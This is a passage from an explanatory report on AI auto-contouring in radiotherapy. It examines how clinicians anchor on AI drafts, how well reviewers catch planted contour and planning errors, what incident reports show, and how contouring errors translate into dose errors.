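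Guberina and colleagues also pooled the 13 physicians' edited contours with the statistical method STAPLE. The pooled contours had a slope of 0.62, slightly better than 0.70, but chance could easily have produced the difference.

Averaging contours reduces error when physicians' errors point in different directions. If the random errors are independent between physicians, averaging 13 contours should shrink the noise from 2.0 mm to about 0.6 mm (2.0 divided by the square root of 13). But if all 13 physicians start from a draft that is off by 10 mm and each leaves about 7 mm of that error, the average contour will still be off by about 7 mm.

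STAPLE's weighting of contributors doesn't help much here and could hurt, because a physician who corrects far more than the others disagrees with them and therefore gets less weight. *Investigation of Bias in Continuous Medical Image Label Fusion* (Xing, Prince and Landman, 2016) showed a related limit in a version of STAPLE for continuous measurements, which cannot determine the contributors' bias from their data. If everyone puts a border 7 mm too far in, their contours look the same as if the true border were there and everyone had found it.

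This is a problem for research as well as for patients. If several experts edit the same draft and a researcher pools their contours into a reference, the reference will contain part of the draft's error, and the software will look more accurate than it is. A second reviewer who checks an edited contour may also be biased toward the draft's error, although the Essen study didn't test that.

### How much dose the target lost

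The safety margin around the CTV can make up for some of what a contour leaves out. Guberina and colleagues calculated the dose to target tissue that lay outside the contour and expressed it as an equivalent uniform dose, the even dose that would have the same effect on the tumour as the uneven one.

With a 3 mm margin around the first algorithm's unedited drafts, 5 of the 13 missed volumes received less than 95% of the prescribed dose. After the physicians' edits, pooled with STAPLE, the number fell to 3, and it fell to 2 with a 5 mm margin and 1 with a 7 mm margin. So the editing protected some of the target. The missed volumes were also small, with a median of 1.4% of the CTV.

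Adaptive treatment is attractive mainly because it allows smaller margins. A 7 mm margin above the bladder, where it expands most, is only at the bottom of the 7 to 15 mm range that departments often use. Guberina and colleagues conclude that margins should allow for errors that physicians leave in the drafts. They estimate that if the test segments were typical of the whole CTV, daily adaptation would let planners reduce the part of the margin that covers changes in anatomy to only 70% of its usual size.

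The effect over a full course of treatment depends on whether the same error recurs. A common formula, which *Investigating Setup Error Differences between Conventional and Ultra‐Hypofractionated Whole Pelvis Radiation Therapy* uses, sets

margin = 2.5 × systematic error + 0.7 × random error,

where both errors are standard deviations. Systematic errors stay the same throughout a patient's treatment, and random errors change from session to session. By this formula, 2 mm of systematic error requires 5 mm of margin, while 2 mm of random error requires only 1.4 mm.

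When a department contours a patient once and uses the plan for weeks, any contouring error is systematic. Guberina and colleagues point out that redrawing the contour each day could make the error random. But if the software misplaces the same part of the bladder wall every day and the physician leaves most of that error uncorrected each time, the error stays systematic.

### Anchoring, or an edge that is hard to see?

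The Essen experiment is good evidence that drafts change final contours. The same physicians corrected different drafts of the same scans in random order, so a faint border that misleads everyone can't explain why the results depended on the draft. But nobody contoured the second scan from scratch, so we don't know how accurate the physicians would have been without a draft, and the data fit two quite different accounts.

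In one case of anchoring, a physician can see the true border to within about 2 mm but stops moving the draft once it looks tolerable. Her final contour is 7 mm off, about 5 mm worse than she could have drawn without the draft.

In the other, she can barely see the border and sensibly compromises between her own reading and the draft. If she weights the two by how reliable she thinks they are, then

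weight on the draft = own variance ÷ (own variance + draft's variance),

where the variances are the squares of the typical errors. This weight is the residual slope. With a weight of 0.7 on the draft, she gives her own reading 0.3. To produce 2.0 mm of noise in the final contour, her own reading would have to scatter by about 6.7 mm, because 0.3 × 6.7 is 2.0. She would also have to expect a typical draft to be about 4.4 mm out. Her unaided contour would then be nearly as wrong as the edited one, even when the draft is 10 mm out, and the draft would have done her little harm.

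The second account is unlikely to be the full explanation. All 13 physicians had the same images, and one of them removed 57% of the error on average, so the images must have contained enough information to remove at least that much. The test segments were also near visible landmarks. However, the researchers chose these segments because two algorithms disagreed about them, and algorithms may disagree most where the image is hard to read.

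Guberina and colleagues therefore looked at the rest of the CTV's surface, where the two algorithms typically differed by only 1.8 mm. They had no correct contour for these parts, so they measured whether editing brought the two versions closer together. The edited versions were still about 75% as far apart as the drafts. The draft's influence evidently extends beyond the hand-picked segments, but many clinicians would knowingly leave a 2 mm difference alone, so they could have chosen to accept much of the remaining gap.

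The study comes from one hospital, and its 13 segments cover only part of the bladder's surface. I expect the slope to differ for other organs and software. The evidence that the draft pulls the edited contour toward its errors seems much stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 0.70.

### A prostate study with unaided contours

*Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) included the comparison the Essen study lacked. Two oncologists in Iran, each with over ten years of experience, contoured 15 prostate cancer patients from scratch. Two months later, they edited drafts from a commercial AI system for the same patients. They did each task twice, at least two weeks apart, and the researchers disguised the repeats by telling them there were 30 patients.

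A panel of one radiologist and two prostate oncologists then agreed on reference contours. For the comparison with this reference, Arjmandi and colleagues added ten more patients. The CTV was the whole prostate and its capsule. All the figures below are average Dice coefficients, with the unaided result first and the edited result second:

| | Agreement between the two oncologists | Draft against reference | First oncologist against reference | Second oncologist against reference |
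|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTV | 0.78 → 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.83 → 0.80 |
| Rectum | 0.76 → 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.86 → 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.91 → 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.91 → 0.94 |
| Right femoral head | 0.88 → 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.95 |
| Left femoral head | 0.87 → 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.95 | 0.94 → 0.93 |

On the CTV, the oncologists agreed with each other much more when they edited the drafts than when they worked unaided, but both agreed less with the reference. Their edits closed only roughly two thirds of the gap between the draft and what each oncologist could do unaided. For the first oncologist, the same thing happened with the rectum.

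Editing did no such harm to the contours of the bladder and femoral heads, whose edges are clear on a scan. Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that clear boundaries protect against automation bias. But the reason may instead be that the drafts of these organs were better. They were about as close to the reference as the oncologists' own contours, so a pull toward them could reduce accuracy only slightly. Clear edges and good drafts went together in this study, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

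The evidence is fairly weak. The study had only two oncologists and made many comparisons, and the drops on the CTV were barely significant (p = 0.030 and 0.045). The oncologists always drew the unaided contours first, though practice would normally favour the edited ones they made later. Arjmandi and colleagues also don't say whether the two oncologists on the reference panel were the same two whose contours the study tested. If they were, the reference may reflect how they draw by hand.

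Some of the distances also seem inconsistent. By HD95, the two oncologists' unaided rectum contours were 20.1 mm from each other but only 4.1 and 2.8 mm from the reference. The percentile cut-off and the different numbers of patients in the two comparisons might explain the mismatch. The Dice results are consistent with each other.

The oncologists may have consciously judged the drafts "good enough" and decided that more editing wasn't worth the time, so Arjmandi and colleagues don't assume that they were careless. This is plausible, because the edited CTVs had a Dice of about 0.8 with the reference, while the oncologists' unaided CTVs had a Dice of only 0.78 with each other. An edited contour would therefore look no more unusual to an oncologist than a colleague's contour. The researchers suggest interviewing clinicians after they contour to help distinguish such decisions from unnoticed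 errors.

### Two dose calculations that flatter a small contour

For nine patients per oncologist, Arjmandi and colleagues also calculated what the differences meant for dose. In their first calculation, they kept a plan designed for the reference contour and measured how well it covered the other contours. The prescription was 70 gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation dose. The figures are the dose that reached at least 95% of the target plus its margin:

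| | Reference contour | Unaided contour | Edited contour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First oncologist | 70 Gy | 46 Gy | 59 Gy |
| Second oncologist | 70 Gy | 57 Gy | 67 Gy |

The edited contours did better in this calculation than the unaided ones, even though they matched the reference less well. Arjmandi and colleagues traced this to the middle of the prostate, where the edited contours, like the drafts, were too small and the unaided ones tended to be too large. A small contour fits easily inside the region that the plan covers, so a contour can score better by leaving out part of the prostate. The results behind these averages also varied widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 38 Gy for the first oncologist's unaided contours.

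For the rectum, the difference was in the opposite direction. The edited contours included slightly more of it than the reference did, which raised the calculated rectal dose. In the first oncologist's patients, the share of the rectum receiving at least 50 Gy was 27% with the edited contour and 20% with the reference, although both were within the hospital's limits.

In the second calculation, planners made a new plan for each contour. Nearly all the differences in target coverage disappeared, and every plan met the hospital's criteria. This shows that the planners could produce an acceptable plan for any of the contours. It is much weaker evidence that the patient would be treated well, because a plan can fully cover a contour and still miss whatever the contour left out.

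The more useful test would be to make a plan from the edited contour and calculate the dose that plan gives to the reference prostate. Arjmandi and colleagues don't report that, so their study can't show whether the lower accuracy of the edited CTVs would have left any patient underdosed. Their plans also used an older four-beam technique, though they cite their own earlier work as evidence that modern plans, where the dose falls off more steeply, would show similar trends.

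### How agreement and error can rise together

Statisticians divide error into bias, which is the part that everyone shares, and variance, which measures how much people scatter around their average. The two add up as follows:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Two clinicians who compare contours can see the variance between them but not a bias they share, because that bias moves both contours in the same direction.

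This example uses the Essen figures for editing, a residual slope of 0.7 and 2 mm of noise. Suppose oncologists working unaided have no shared bias but scatter by 3 mm, and then edit a draft whose border is off by either 2 mm or 5 mm. The typical values here are root mean squares.

| | Unaided | Edited, draft 2 mm out | Edited, draft 5 mm out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | 0 mm | 1.4 mm | 3.5 mm |
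| Scatter | 3.0 mm | 2.0 mm | 2.0 mm |
| Typical gap between two oncologists | 4.2 mm | 2.8 mm | 2.8 mm |
| Typical distance from the true border | 3.0 mm | 2.4 mm | 4.0 mm |

Both drafts increase agreement among the oncologists by the same amount. The better draft also makes them more accurate, while the worse one increases their typical error by a third. Someone who measured only agreement would judge the two drafts equally successful.

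In this example, editing beats unaided contouring as long as the draft is off by less than about 3.2 mm. That is slightly more than the oncologists' own typical error, so a draft can be a little less accurate than an oncologist's own contour and still help by reducing scatter. The prostate results are consistent with this. The CTV drafts were much worse than the oncologists' own contours and made the edited versions worse, while the bladder drafts were about as good as the oncologists' contours and did not.

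The assumption that unaided oncologists share no bias favors them. If they all trained in the same department, they may well share a habit that a draft following a published guideline could correct.

### When convergence is a gain

The draft's pull on the edited contour can be seen as part of what makes the software useful. Differences between clinicians are a problem in radiotherapy because they make a patient's treatment depend partly on who is working that day. A draft that follows the shared contouring guidelines may be an effective way to get clinicians to use them. For a CTV, where nobody can see the true edge, agreement with a well-founded guideline may be the best standard available.

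The systematic review *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* collected 25 studies in which clinicians edited automatic contours. In nearly all of them, edited contours agreed more closely with one another than unaided ones did. Agreement improved most consistently for organs with clear boundaries, such as the lungs, bladder and heart, but some differences remained in every study.

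Some gains in agreement were so large that they are hard to explain by better contouring alone. In a study by Pang and colleagues that the review covers, the Dice for the brachial plexus, the nerves running from the neck to the arm, was 0.33 without drafts and 0.89 with them. These nerves are difficult to see on CT. The clinicians edited drafts on some scans and drew from scratch on others, which complicates the comparison, but they probably agreed so well because they kept much of what the software had drawn. Whether that helped patients depends on whether the software had put the nerves in the right place.

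According to the review, greater consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Of its 25 studies, only the one by Arjmandi and colleagues explicitly assessed automation bias. Another concern in the review is that clinicians in several studies saw the same scans twice within a month, so they might have remembered their first contours, which could inflate agreement. Those memories could also hide some of the draft's influence, since a clinician who remembers her own contour can rely on that as well as the draft.

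A few studies did measure accuracy, and most of them favour editing. *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, the Chinese rectal cancer study, has the strongest design. Besides comparing groups of past patients, the researchers asked six oncologists to contour 21 cases. For each set of cases, they drew lots to decide which pair of oncologists would contour by hand, which would edit drafts from the original model and which would edit drafts from the updated one. No oncologist saw a case twice, so memory couldn't affect the results.

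| Average Dice for the CTV | Unaided | Original model's drafts, edited | Updated model's drafts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two oncologists | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Agreement with the reference | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Here agreement and accuracy rose together, but accuracy was measured against the hospital's own final treatment contour for each patient. The hospital had trained both models on its own data, so the drafts probably reflected its usual way of contouring, and moving oncologists closer to the drafts would also move them closer to the reference. The hospital had used AI drafts in routine care since 2018, and the researchers don't say whether the reference contours for these 21 patients began as drafts. If they did, part of the apparent gain in accuracy is circular.

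Other studies point the same way, with various weaknesses:

- Ding, Maspero and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning on CT-based organ-at-risk delineation for flank irradiation*, had 12 specialists from nine countries contour organs in children with kidney tumours. Editing drafts significantly improved accuracy for seven organs and reduced variation for the pancreas and heart.
- In *Comprehensive clinical evaluation of deep learning-based auto-segmentation for radiotherapy* (2023), on cervical cancer, oncologists from outside hospitals came closer to the original hand-drawn contours when they had drafts. The average Dice rose from 0.76 to 0.82.
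- Hosny, Bitterman and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical validation of deep learning algorithms for radiotherapy targeting*, gave eight oncologists lung tumour contours to edit without saying whether a person or AI had drawn them. AI drafts reduced variation by 32%, and the edited contours didn't differ significantly from unaided ones. But with only ten patients in the AI group and 14 in the unaided group, a moderate loss of accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed.
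- *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool* (2022) covers an older kind of software. Oncologists judged edited and unaided pelvic contours without knowing which were which. In eight of 96 comparisons they accepted only the edited contour, and in four only the unaided one. The researchers found no sign of bias but caution that their sample may have been too small to detect it.

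These results are compatible with the Essen study. A pull toward the draft improves a contour whenever the draft is closer to the truth than the clinician would have been alone. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues in Bangladesh, junior oncologists working unaided were less accurate than the drafts, so being pulled toward the drafts could help them. The Iranian oncologists were much better than their software at contouring the prostate, so the same pull could make their contours worse.

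Even when the average improves, the draft can be badly wrong for individual patients. The rectal cancer system, which used only CT scans, misidentified a pelvic floor muscle as an involved lymph node. It also couldn't extend the CTV to the lymph nodes along the aorta when a patient's other scans suggested that the cancer had spread there. With a residual slope of 0.7, a border that is 20 mm out would still be 14 mm out after review. The slope is probably lower for errors this large, because a reviewer who notices one may delete that part of the draft and start again.

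## Which errors reviewers catch and which they miss

The errors in the Essen drafts were accidental, so the researchers had to find them before they could see what physicians did about them. A more direct method is to plant errors among sound drafts, such as a spinal cord contour that stops five slices early, and check which errors reviewers miss.

### How planted errors fill the gap in an audit

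In the example of Anna and Ben, both changed 30 drafts in 100, though Anna missed 10% of the harmful errors and Ben missed 70%. A tester who planted the errors would see this difference straight away, and could also count the sound drafts that each of them changed needlessly. With both rates, a department could rearrange the earlier audit formula to estimate p, the share of its real drafts that are faulty:

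p = (share of drafts changed − u) ÷ (1 − m − u),

where m is the miss rate and u the share of sound drafts changed anyway. For Anna this gives (0.30 − 0.15) ÷ (1 − 0.10 − 0.15) = 0.20, which is correct. For Ben, the top and bottom are both zero. He changes 30% of the faulty drafts and 30% of the sound ones, so his edits carry no information about which drafts are wrong.

An error is harder to score when a reviewer fixes only part of it. Suppose a tester moves a border out by 10 mm and the reviewer brings it back by 3 mm, as the average physician in Essen would. This counts as a catch if any edit in the right place is enough, but as a miss if the border has to end up within 3 mm of the correct position. Miss rates from studies with different scoring rules are therefore only roughly comparable.

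The tester also has to choose errors worth catching. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) publishes mock treatment plans for training, with embedded errors drawn from a formal risk assessment (*Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan Review*). In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) used only errors that had happened at least once and would cause at least a dose error in the final plan.

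### Errors planted in contours

OSAIRIS is an open-source AI system that contours organs at risk in the head and neck and the male pelvis. As part of its development into a medical device, Constantinou, Hoole and Wong (*OSAIRIS*, 2025) ran a "Mystery Shopping" experiment to test whether clinicians would notice and correct errors in its contours. Editing removed 72% of the head and neck errors and 81% of the prostate errors. The researchers also found that clinicians anchored on the software's contours, and this effect seemed stronger for some structures than for others.

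The OSAIRIS figures look much better than the Essen result, but are not directly comparable with it. Physicians in the Essen study removed only 30% of the average error, which is a share of each error's size, while the OSAIRIS figures are shares of the number of errors. The structures also differed, since the Essen physicians were editing CTVs.

More errors remained after review in the head and neck than in the prostate. The software also saved more time there, about 30 minutes (67%) compared with about 5 minutes (36%) for the prostate, which implies that clinicians still spent roughly 15 minutes on a head and neck case. Some of the saving may have come from checking less, but a comparison of two body sites can't establish that, especially as the head and neck contains many small organs that are hard to contour.

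In a separate exercise, clinicians rated contours without knowing whether a clinician or the AI had drawn them, and they didn't rate the clinicians' gold standard contours more highly than the AI's. This is encouraging about the quality of the drafts, but it also suggests that reviewers can't rely on a bad AI contour looking machine-made.

Reviewers can easily overlook a missing piece of a contour. Nealon and colleagues tested the Radiation Planning Assistant, a contouring and planning system that MD Anderson is developing for clinics with few resources. They told participants that they were evaluating the system's usability and didn't mention errors. In one task, physicists uploaded a patient's finished contours, matched the contour names to the system's list, looked through a PDF of every slice and approved the contours.

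The two planted errors were an AI-drafted clinical target volume (CTV) for cervical cancer with ten slices deleted and a CTV with one whole side deleted. The first physicist caught one of them. That session revealed a bug that had stopped the system from reporting large edits. The researchers fixed it and started again with five patients and only the deleted-slices error, which all the remaining physicists missed.

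When Nealon and colleagues asked why, the physicists said that they had seen the task as a way to move the case along, that contouring wasn't part of their job, and that they didn't feel comfortable questioning the software or the physicians. The result is weak evidence about how oncologists would do, because there were so few physicists and all were working outside their usual role. It is better evidence that a department can add an approval step that doesn't work as a check.

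Reviewers can also notice an error and approve it anyway. In another task, five radiation therapists reviewed CT scans with three planted errors, such as a scan that cut off part of the patient. Four caught all three. The fifth pointed out every error aloud and clearly understood the risks, but was distracted by something in the surroundings and approved all the scans.

### Wrong inputs and correct-looking plans

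Some errors happen before the AI runs. A newer prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant contours a prostate cancer patient's scan and produces a complete treatment plan, but only after a person enters the targets, the prescribed dose and the safety margin. The software adds the margin to the clinical target volume (CTV) to make the planning target volume (PTV), the region the beams must cover.

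In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) had the system plan 20 cases, five of them with wrong entries. The correct prescription for the prostate was 60 Gy, with a margin of 4 mm towards the back and 6 mm in all other directions. Of the five cases with wrong entries, one had a prescription of 66 Gy, three had a margin of 3 mm in every direction, and one had both errors. Half of the 20 patients had difficult anatomy, to give reviewers other problems to find.

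Five physicists with three months to ten years of clinical experience reviewed every plan in their usual planning software. They had the department's directive, which gave the correct margins, and each patient's correct prescription and targets. They didn't have the form on which someone had entered the wrong values, because Court and colleagues assumed that a busy reviewer might never open it. Their instructions were to assume that a physician had already reviewed each plan.

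| | Phase 1 (patients 1–10) | Phase 2 (patients 11–20) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists who caught the wrong prescription | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Physicists who caught both wrong margins | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Correct margins flagged as wrong, physicist A | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Correct margins flagged as wrong, physicist B | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Correct margins flagged as wrong, physicist C | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

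The last three rows give counts calculated from the study's percentages. The prescription results are slightly uncertain because the paper's text mentions two wrong prescriptions in phase 2, while its list of cases shows one. If each phase had only one, the overall detection rate would be 70%, but Court and colleagues report 80%. Nobody flagged a correct prescription as wrong.

The other two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The three who did check margins caught all four, though this could partly be chance. Physicist A flagged 18 of the 20 plans, and someone who flagged 18 at random would catch all four errors 63% of the time. Physicist C flagged ten, and someone who flagged ten at random would catch all four only 4% of the time, so C could probably tell good margins from bad to some extent.

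Together, the three physicists flagged 65% of the correct margins. If one real plan in 100 had a wrong margin, reviewers like these would raise about 64 false alarms for each true one, and colleagues would soon learn to ignore their warnings.

Reviewers were better at checking the prescription than the margin because they could compare two numbers, the dose in the directive and the dose in the plan. To check a margin, they had to measure the gap between two curved surfaces in three dimensions. Two physicists used a measuring tool, and one recreated the margin in the planning software. Different programs expand the same contour slightly differently, so a recreated margin may not match the original exactly.

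The plan itself gives no hint of the mistake. The software draws a PTV that is too small and then finds beams that cover it well, so a reviewer who checks the dose against that PTV will find that it meets the requirements. The shortfall appears only when somebody applies the correct margin. These are the median doses that reached at least 98% of each target:

| Target | Required dose | Dose to the PTV in the plan | Dose to the correct PTV |
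|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 57.0 Gy | 59.0 Gy | 56.2 Gy |
| Seminal vesicles | 44.65 Gy | 46.2 Gy | 43.6 Gy |
| Pelvic lymph nodes | 44.65 Gy | 44.9 Gy | 41.8 Gy |

The lost dose is in the margin, so it would matter mainly for patients whose prostate moves.

In phase 2, Court and colleagues added a label to each PTV's name to show whether its margin was standard or non-standard, but detection didn't improve. They suggest that reviewers didn't expect to find margin information in a name. In phase 3, the physicists reviewed the first ten plans again with an extra outline 5 mm outside the CTV for comparison. This didn't reduce false alarms. One physicist who had previously ignored margins began to flag them, but only after learning that margins were an issue.

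All five physicists worked at one institution and saw only prostate plans. Court and colleagues argue that more testing is unlikely to change a negative result. That seems right for the claim that physicists can't be relied on to catch wrong margins, though the exact rates could easily differ elsewhere. The study also left out the oncologist and the therapists, who might have caught some of the errors.

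A wrong input can affect contours in the same way. If somebody requests the wrong lymph node levels, the AI may contour those levels perfectly. Nealon and colleagues planted this mistake in a request form for head and neck cancer, and two of four trainee oncologists missed it even though they had the correct prescription to compare it with. After the researchers rearranged the form to list the left and right sides of the neck separately, all five new trainees caught it. This mistake seems easier to catch on a clear form than in the finished contours, where each outline could accurately trace the wrong region.

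### How many errors standard plan review catches

Physicists were doing pre-treatment plan reviews long before AI contouring, and they have never caught every error. In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) put 17 kinds of error into six mock treatment charts and gave the charts to eight physicists, who caught 67% of the errors (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%).

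Reviewers catch errors in automated plans at a similar rate. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, gave eight physicists ten plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant, five of them with errors. The physicists caught 68% of the errors, and eight trainee physicists caught 53%. Both groups had training materials that described possible errors, but many participants hadn't gone through all of them. With a checklist, the physicists caught 88%, though by then they had practised on the first ten plans, and a separate group of trainees caught 70%.

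These averages hide large differences between errors:

| Planted error | Share of reviews that caught it | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Isocentre (the point the beams rotate around) wrong in the reference X-ray image | 93% | Gopan and colleagues |
| Planned dose different from the prescribed dose | 92% | Gopan and colleagues |
| Target coverage different from what the prescription intended | 50% for physicists, 0% for trainees | Nealon and colleagues |
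| Isocentre wrong in the planning system | 38% | Gopan and colleagues |
| Dose scaled too high or too low | 25% | Nealon and colleagues |
| Plan based on the wrong CT scan | 0% | Gopan and colleagues |

The two isocentre results suggest that detection depends heavily on where an error appears. Physicists nearly always noticed a misplaced isocentre in the reference image but usually missed one in the planning system. Using the wrong CT scan is another input error. A plan built on an old scan can be internally consistent, with contours that fit the anatomy on that scan, so a reviewer has to think to check the scan itself. The confidence interval for this error's detection rate extends up to 39% because the estimate rests on only about six reviews.

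Later checks also protect patients. *Quality control quantification* estimated that physicists' plan review could detect 63% of reported incidents. No other single check reached 50%, but seven checks together reached 97%. This is less reassuring for contours than for radiotherapy in general, because several of the seven, such as X-ray films and dose measurements taken at the treatment machine, mainly test whether the machine delivers the approved plan. Confirming accurate delivery won't reveal that the plan aims at the wrong border.

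Reviewers seem to miss real errors as well as planted ones. In *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool*, researchers ran checking software on patients' charts after four physicists had finished with them. The software found errors in about 27% of one physicist's charts and 35% to 47% of the others', though the differences between physicists could be due to chance. Contours with gaps made up 65% of the contour errors. Many of these gaps may have been harmless, and AI hadn't necessarily drawn the contours. Still, experienced physicists evidently let gaps through in ordinary work, as they did in the test with deleted slices.

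### Errors by visibility

| Type of error | Example | What reviewers tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | The software labels the bladder as a kidney | Probably correct it, though few tests have measured this directly |
| Subtle boundary | A border is 5 to 10 mm out | Often notice it, but correct too little |
| Missing structure | A contour skips slices, or a lymph node region has no contour | Often overlook it unless they are looking for gaps |
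| Wrong input | The margin is too small, or the scan is the wrong one | Miss it unless they check the input separately |

The bladder example comes from *Artificial intelligence auto-contouring to aid radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023), an assessment for NICE, which advises the NHS on new treatments and technology. A manufacturer had said its software might occasionally make this mistake. Gross errors like this draw attention because they look plainly wrong on the screen, and staff at Imperial caught several.

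When a boundary error is subtle, the reviewer can at least see the line and compare it with the nearby edge. As in Essen, the main problem is anchoring, and a simple count of caught and missed errors is a poor measure of it.

When part of a structure is missing, the reviewer has no line to check and must remember what should be there. This can make a large error harder to notice than a small one. If the slices in the cervical cancer test were 3 mm thick, the ten deleted slices covered 3 cm of the target. Such gaps are much easier to see in a side view.

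When the input is wrong, even a perfect knowledge of anatomy may not help a reviewer catch the error. The contours can be right for the scan, and the dose right for the contours, even though the scan is from an earlier stage of the patient's treatment. Inspecting the output more carefully does little to help, because the information that would expose the mistake isn't in the output.

### Incident reports

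No published incident report seems to identify an uncorrected AI contour that reached planning or treatment. For the 2023 assessment, NICE's reviewers searched five years of device reports to the US Food and Drug Administration and alerts from the UK's medicines regulator. They found two relevant alerts, both about how one company's planning software tracked dose, not about its contouring algorithm. The search predates much of the current use of AI contouring.

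None of the studies that the assessment prioritised reported harm to patients. The assessment's reviewers attributed this to the rule that a clinician must approve every contour. They also pointed to many individual AI contours that were unusable or would have led to a dangerously high dose to an organ, so patients could have been harmed if nobody had checked.

The UK Health Security Agency's *Triannual RTE analysis and learning report* covers 4,277 radiotherapy events that UK hospitals reported voluntarily between December 2025 and March 2026. About 97% of them had little or no effect on the patient. The contouring of targets and organs at risk was the primary issue in 94 events, but the breakdown by type of event doesn't separate AI drafts from hand-drawn contours.

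Hospitals in the United States can report incidents to the Radiation Oncology Incident Learning System (RO-ILS). *RO-ILS Education*, from the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO), lists 22 case studies from the system. Two of the titles concern contouring and another describes alignment software that matched the wrong vertebra, but none mentions AI contours. Reports in the same database do point to approval as a weak point. *Use of automation to eliminate shift errors* reports that an analysis of the 396 highest-priority events put 44% of them into three groups, one of which was "problematic plan approved for treatment".

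The lack of AI cases is only weak evidence of safety. Staff can only report errors they notice, and a CTV that stops 7 mm short may have no visible consequence until the cancer returns. Even then, the error may go unnoticed, because cancer can also return after perfect treatment. If staff do find the error, they may not record the software's part in it. An analysis of UK event reports in ESTRO's 2026 abstracts found that most providers often blamed individual factors and rarely identified wider system factors. If a clinician approves a bad AI contour, the report may well describe the error as the clinician's mistake.

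### How tests differ from routine review

People who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual, much as one radiographer in Cyprus edited far more after Doolan and colleagues presented their monitoring results. Researchers can reduce this effect by hiding the test in ordinary work. Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020), in *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, randomly inserted plans with simulated errors into the meetings where radiation oncologists review one another's cases.

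Hiding a study's purpose can also make reviewers do worse than they would in the clinic. The physicists who missed the deleted slices thought they were judging a user interface, and no patient's treatment depended on their review.

Errors are also far more common in tests than in practice. Court and colleagues planted them in a quarter of the plans, and the checklist study had them in half. AAPM's *Simulated error training for the physics plan and chart review* (2024) notes that a physicist may check several real plans before finding a significant problem. Temple and Rowbottom, in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, found that gross failures were extremely rare in AI contours of the head and neck. Frequent errors give reviewers good reason to stay suspicious, so tests probably overstate how well they would catch rare ones.

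However, reviewers don't always become suspicious when errors are frequent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The review cautions against applying these figures to practice because the experiment didn't use a real AI product.

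A planted-error test also can't measure how often real drafts are wrong, which matters as much to patients as the miss rate does. If one draft in 500 had a serious error and reviewers missed 28% of these errors, about one approved case in 1,800 would contain a serious error. If errors were so rare that reviewers became less watchful and missed 60%, the figure would be about one in 830.

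## When leaving an AI contour unedited does no harm

Researchers testing reviewers plant errors that would change a patient's treatment, but most errors in real drafts misplace an organ's edge by a millimetre or two. Many of these would hardly change the dose, so a reviewer who leaves them alone may be using her time well.

Suppose a clinician has 15 minutes to review the contours of 20 organs. She could spend 45 seconds on each, or 20 seconds on each of the 15 organs far from the target and two minutes on each of the five beside it. If errors in the distant organs can't affect the plan, the uneven split is safer, even though an audit would find more unedited contours.

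Slow editing can also do harm in online adaptive radiotherapy, because the patient's bladder keeps filling while staff work, which puts the contours out of date. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) say in *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* that the whole process should therefore take only minutes, but that junior doctors still need about ten minutes just to edit the pelvic organs.

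This is a good argument for light editing if most of the remaining errors barely affect the dose and clinicians can recognise the exceptions.

### How a contour error becomes a dose error

Suppose an AI draft of the rectum's contour leaves out a strip beside the prostate. The dose report then excludes the strip, so the rectum looks better spared than it is. The planning software also isn't instructed to keep the beams off the strip. A wrong contour can therefore change both the reported dose and the dose the patient receives.

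The size of the effect depends on the dose gradient, which is how quickly the dose falls with distance. At an organ's border,

change in dose ≈ gradient × distance the border moves.

Near the edge of the target, the dose might fall by 3 Gy per millimetre, so a 2 mm contouring error changes the dose at the border by 6 Gy. Far from the beams, the gradient might be 0.05 Gy per millimetre, and the same error changes the dose by only 0.1 Gy. The direction of the error also matters, because a shift along a line of equal dose leaves the dose at the border unchanged.

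For organs such as the spinal cord, where damage at one point can disable everything below it, planners limit the maximum dose. A thin sliver of contour in the wrong place can change this figure. For organs such as the lungs and salivary glands, whose healthy parts can compensate for damaged ones, planners usually limit the mean dose or the share of the organ above some dose. If a draft wrongly adds tissue to an organ,

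change in mean dose = added tissue's share of the enlarged organ × (dose in the added tissue − old mean dose).

A draft might add 3 cubic centimetres to a 30 cubic centimetre parotid gland with a mean dose of 20 Gy. If the extra tissue receives 22 Gy, the mean rises by only 0.2 Gy. If it receives 60 Gy because it lies inside the target region, the mean rises by 3.6 Gy.

Targets have some protection from their safety margin. If a CTV stops 2 mm short and planners add a 5 mm margin, the missing tissue still lies inside the region that gets the full dose, provided the patient doesn't move much. The common margin formula includes 2.5 times the systematic error, and independent errors combine as squares:

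systematic error = √(positioning error² + contouring error²)

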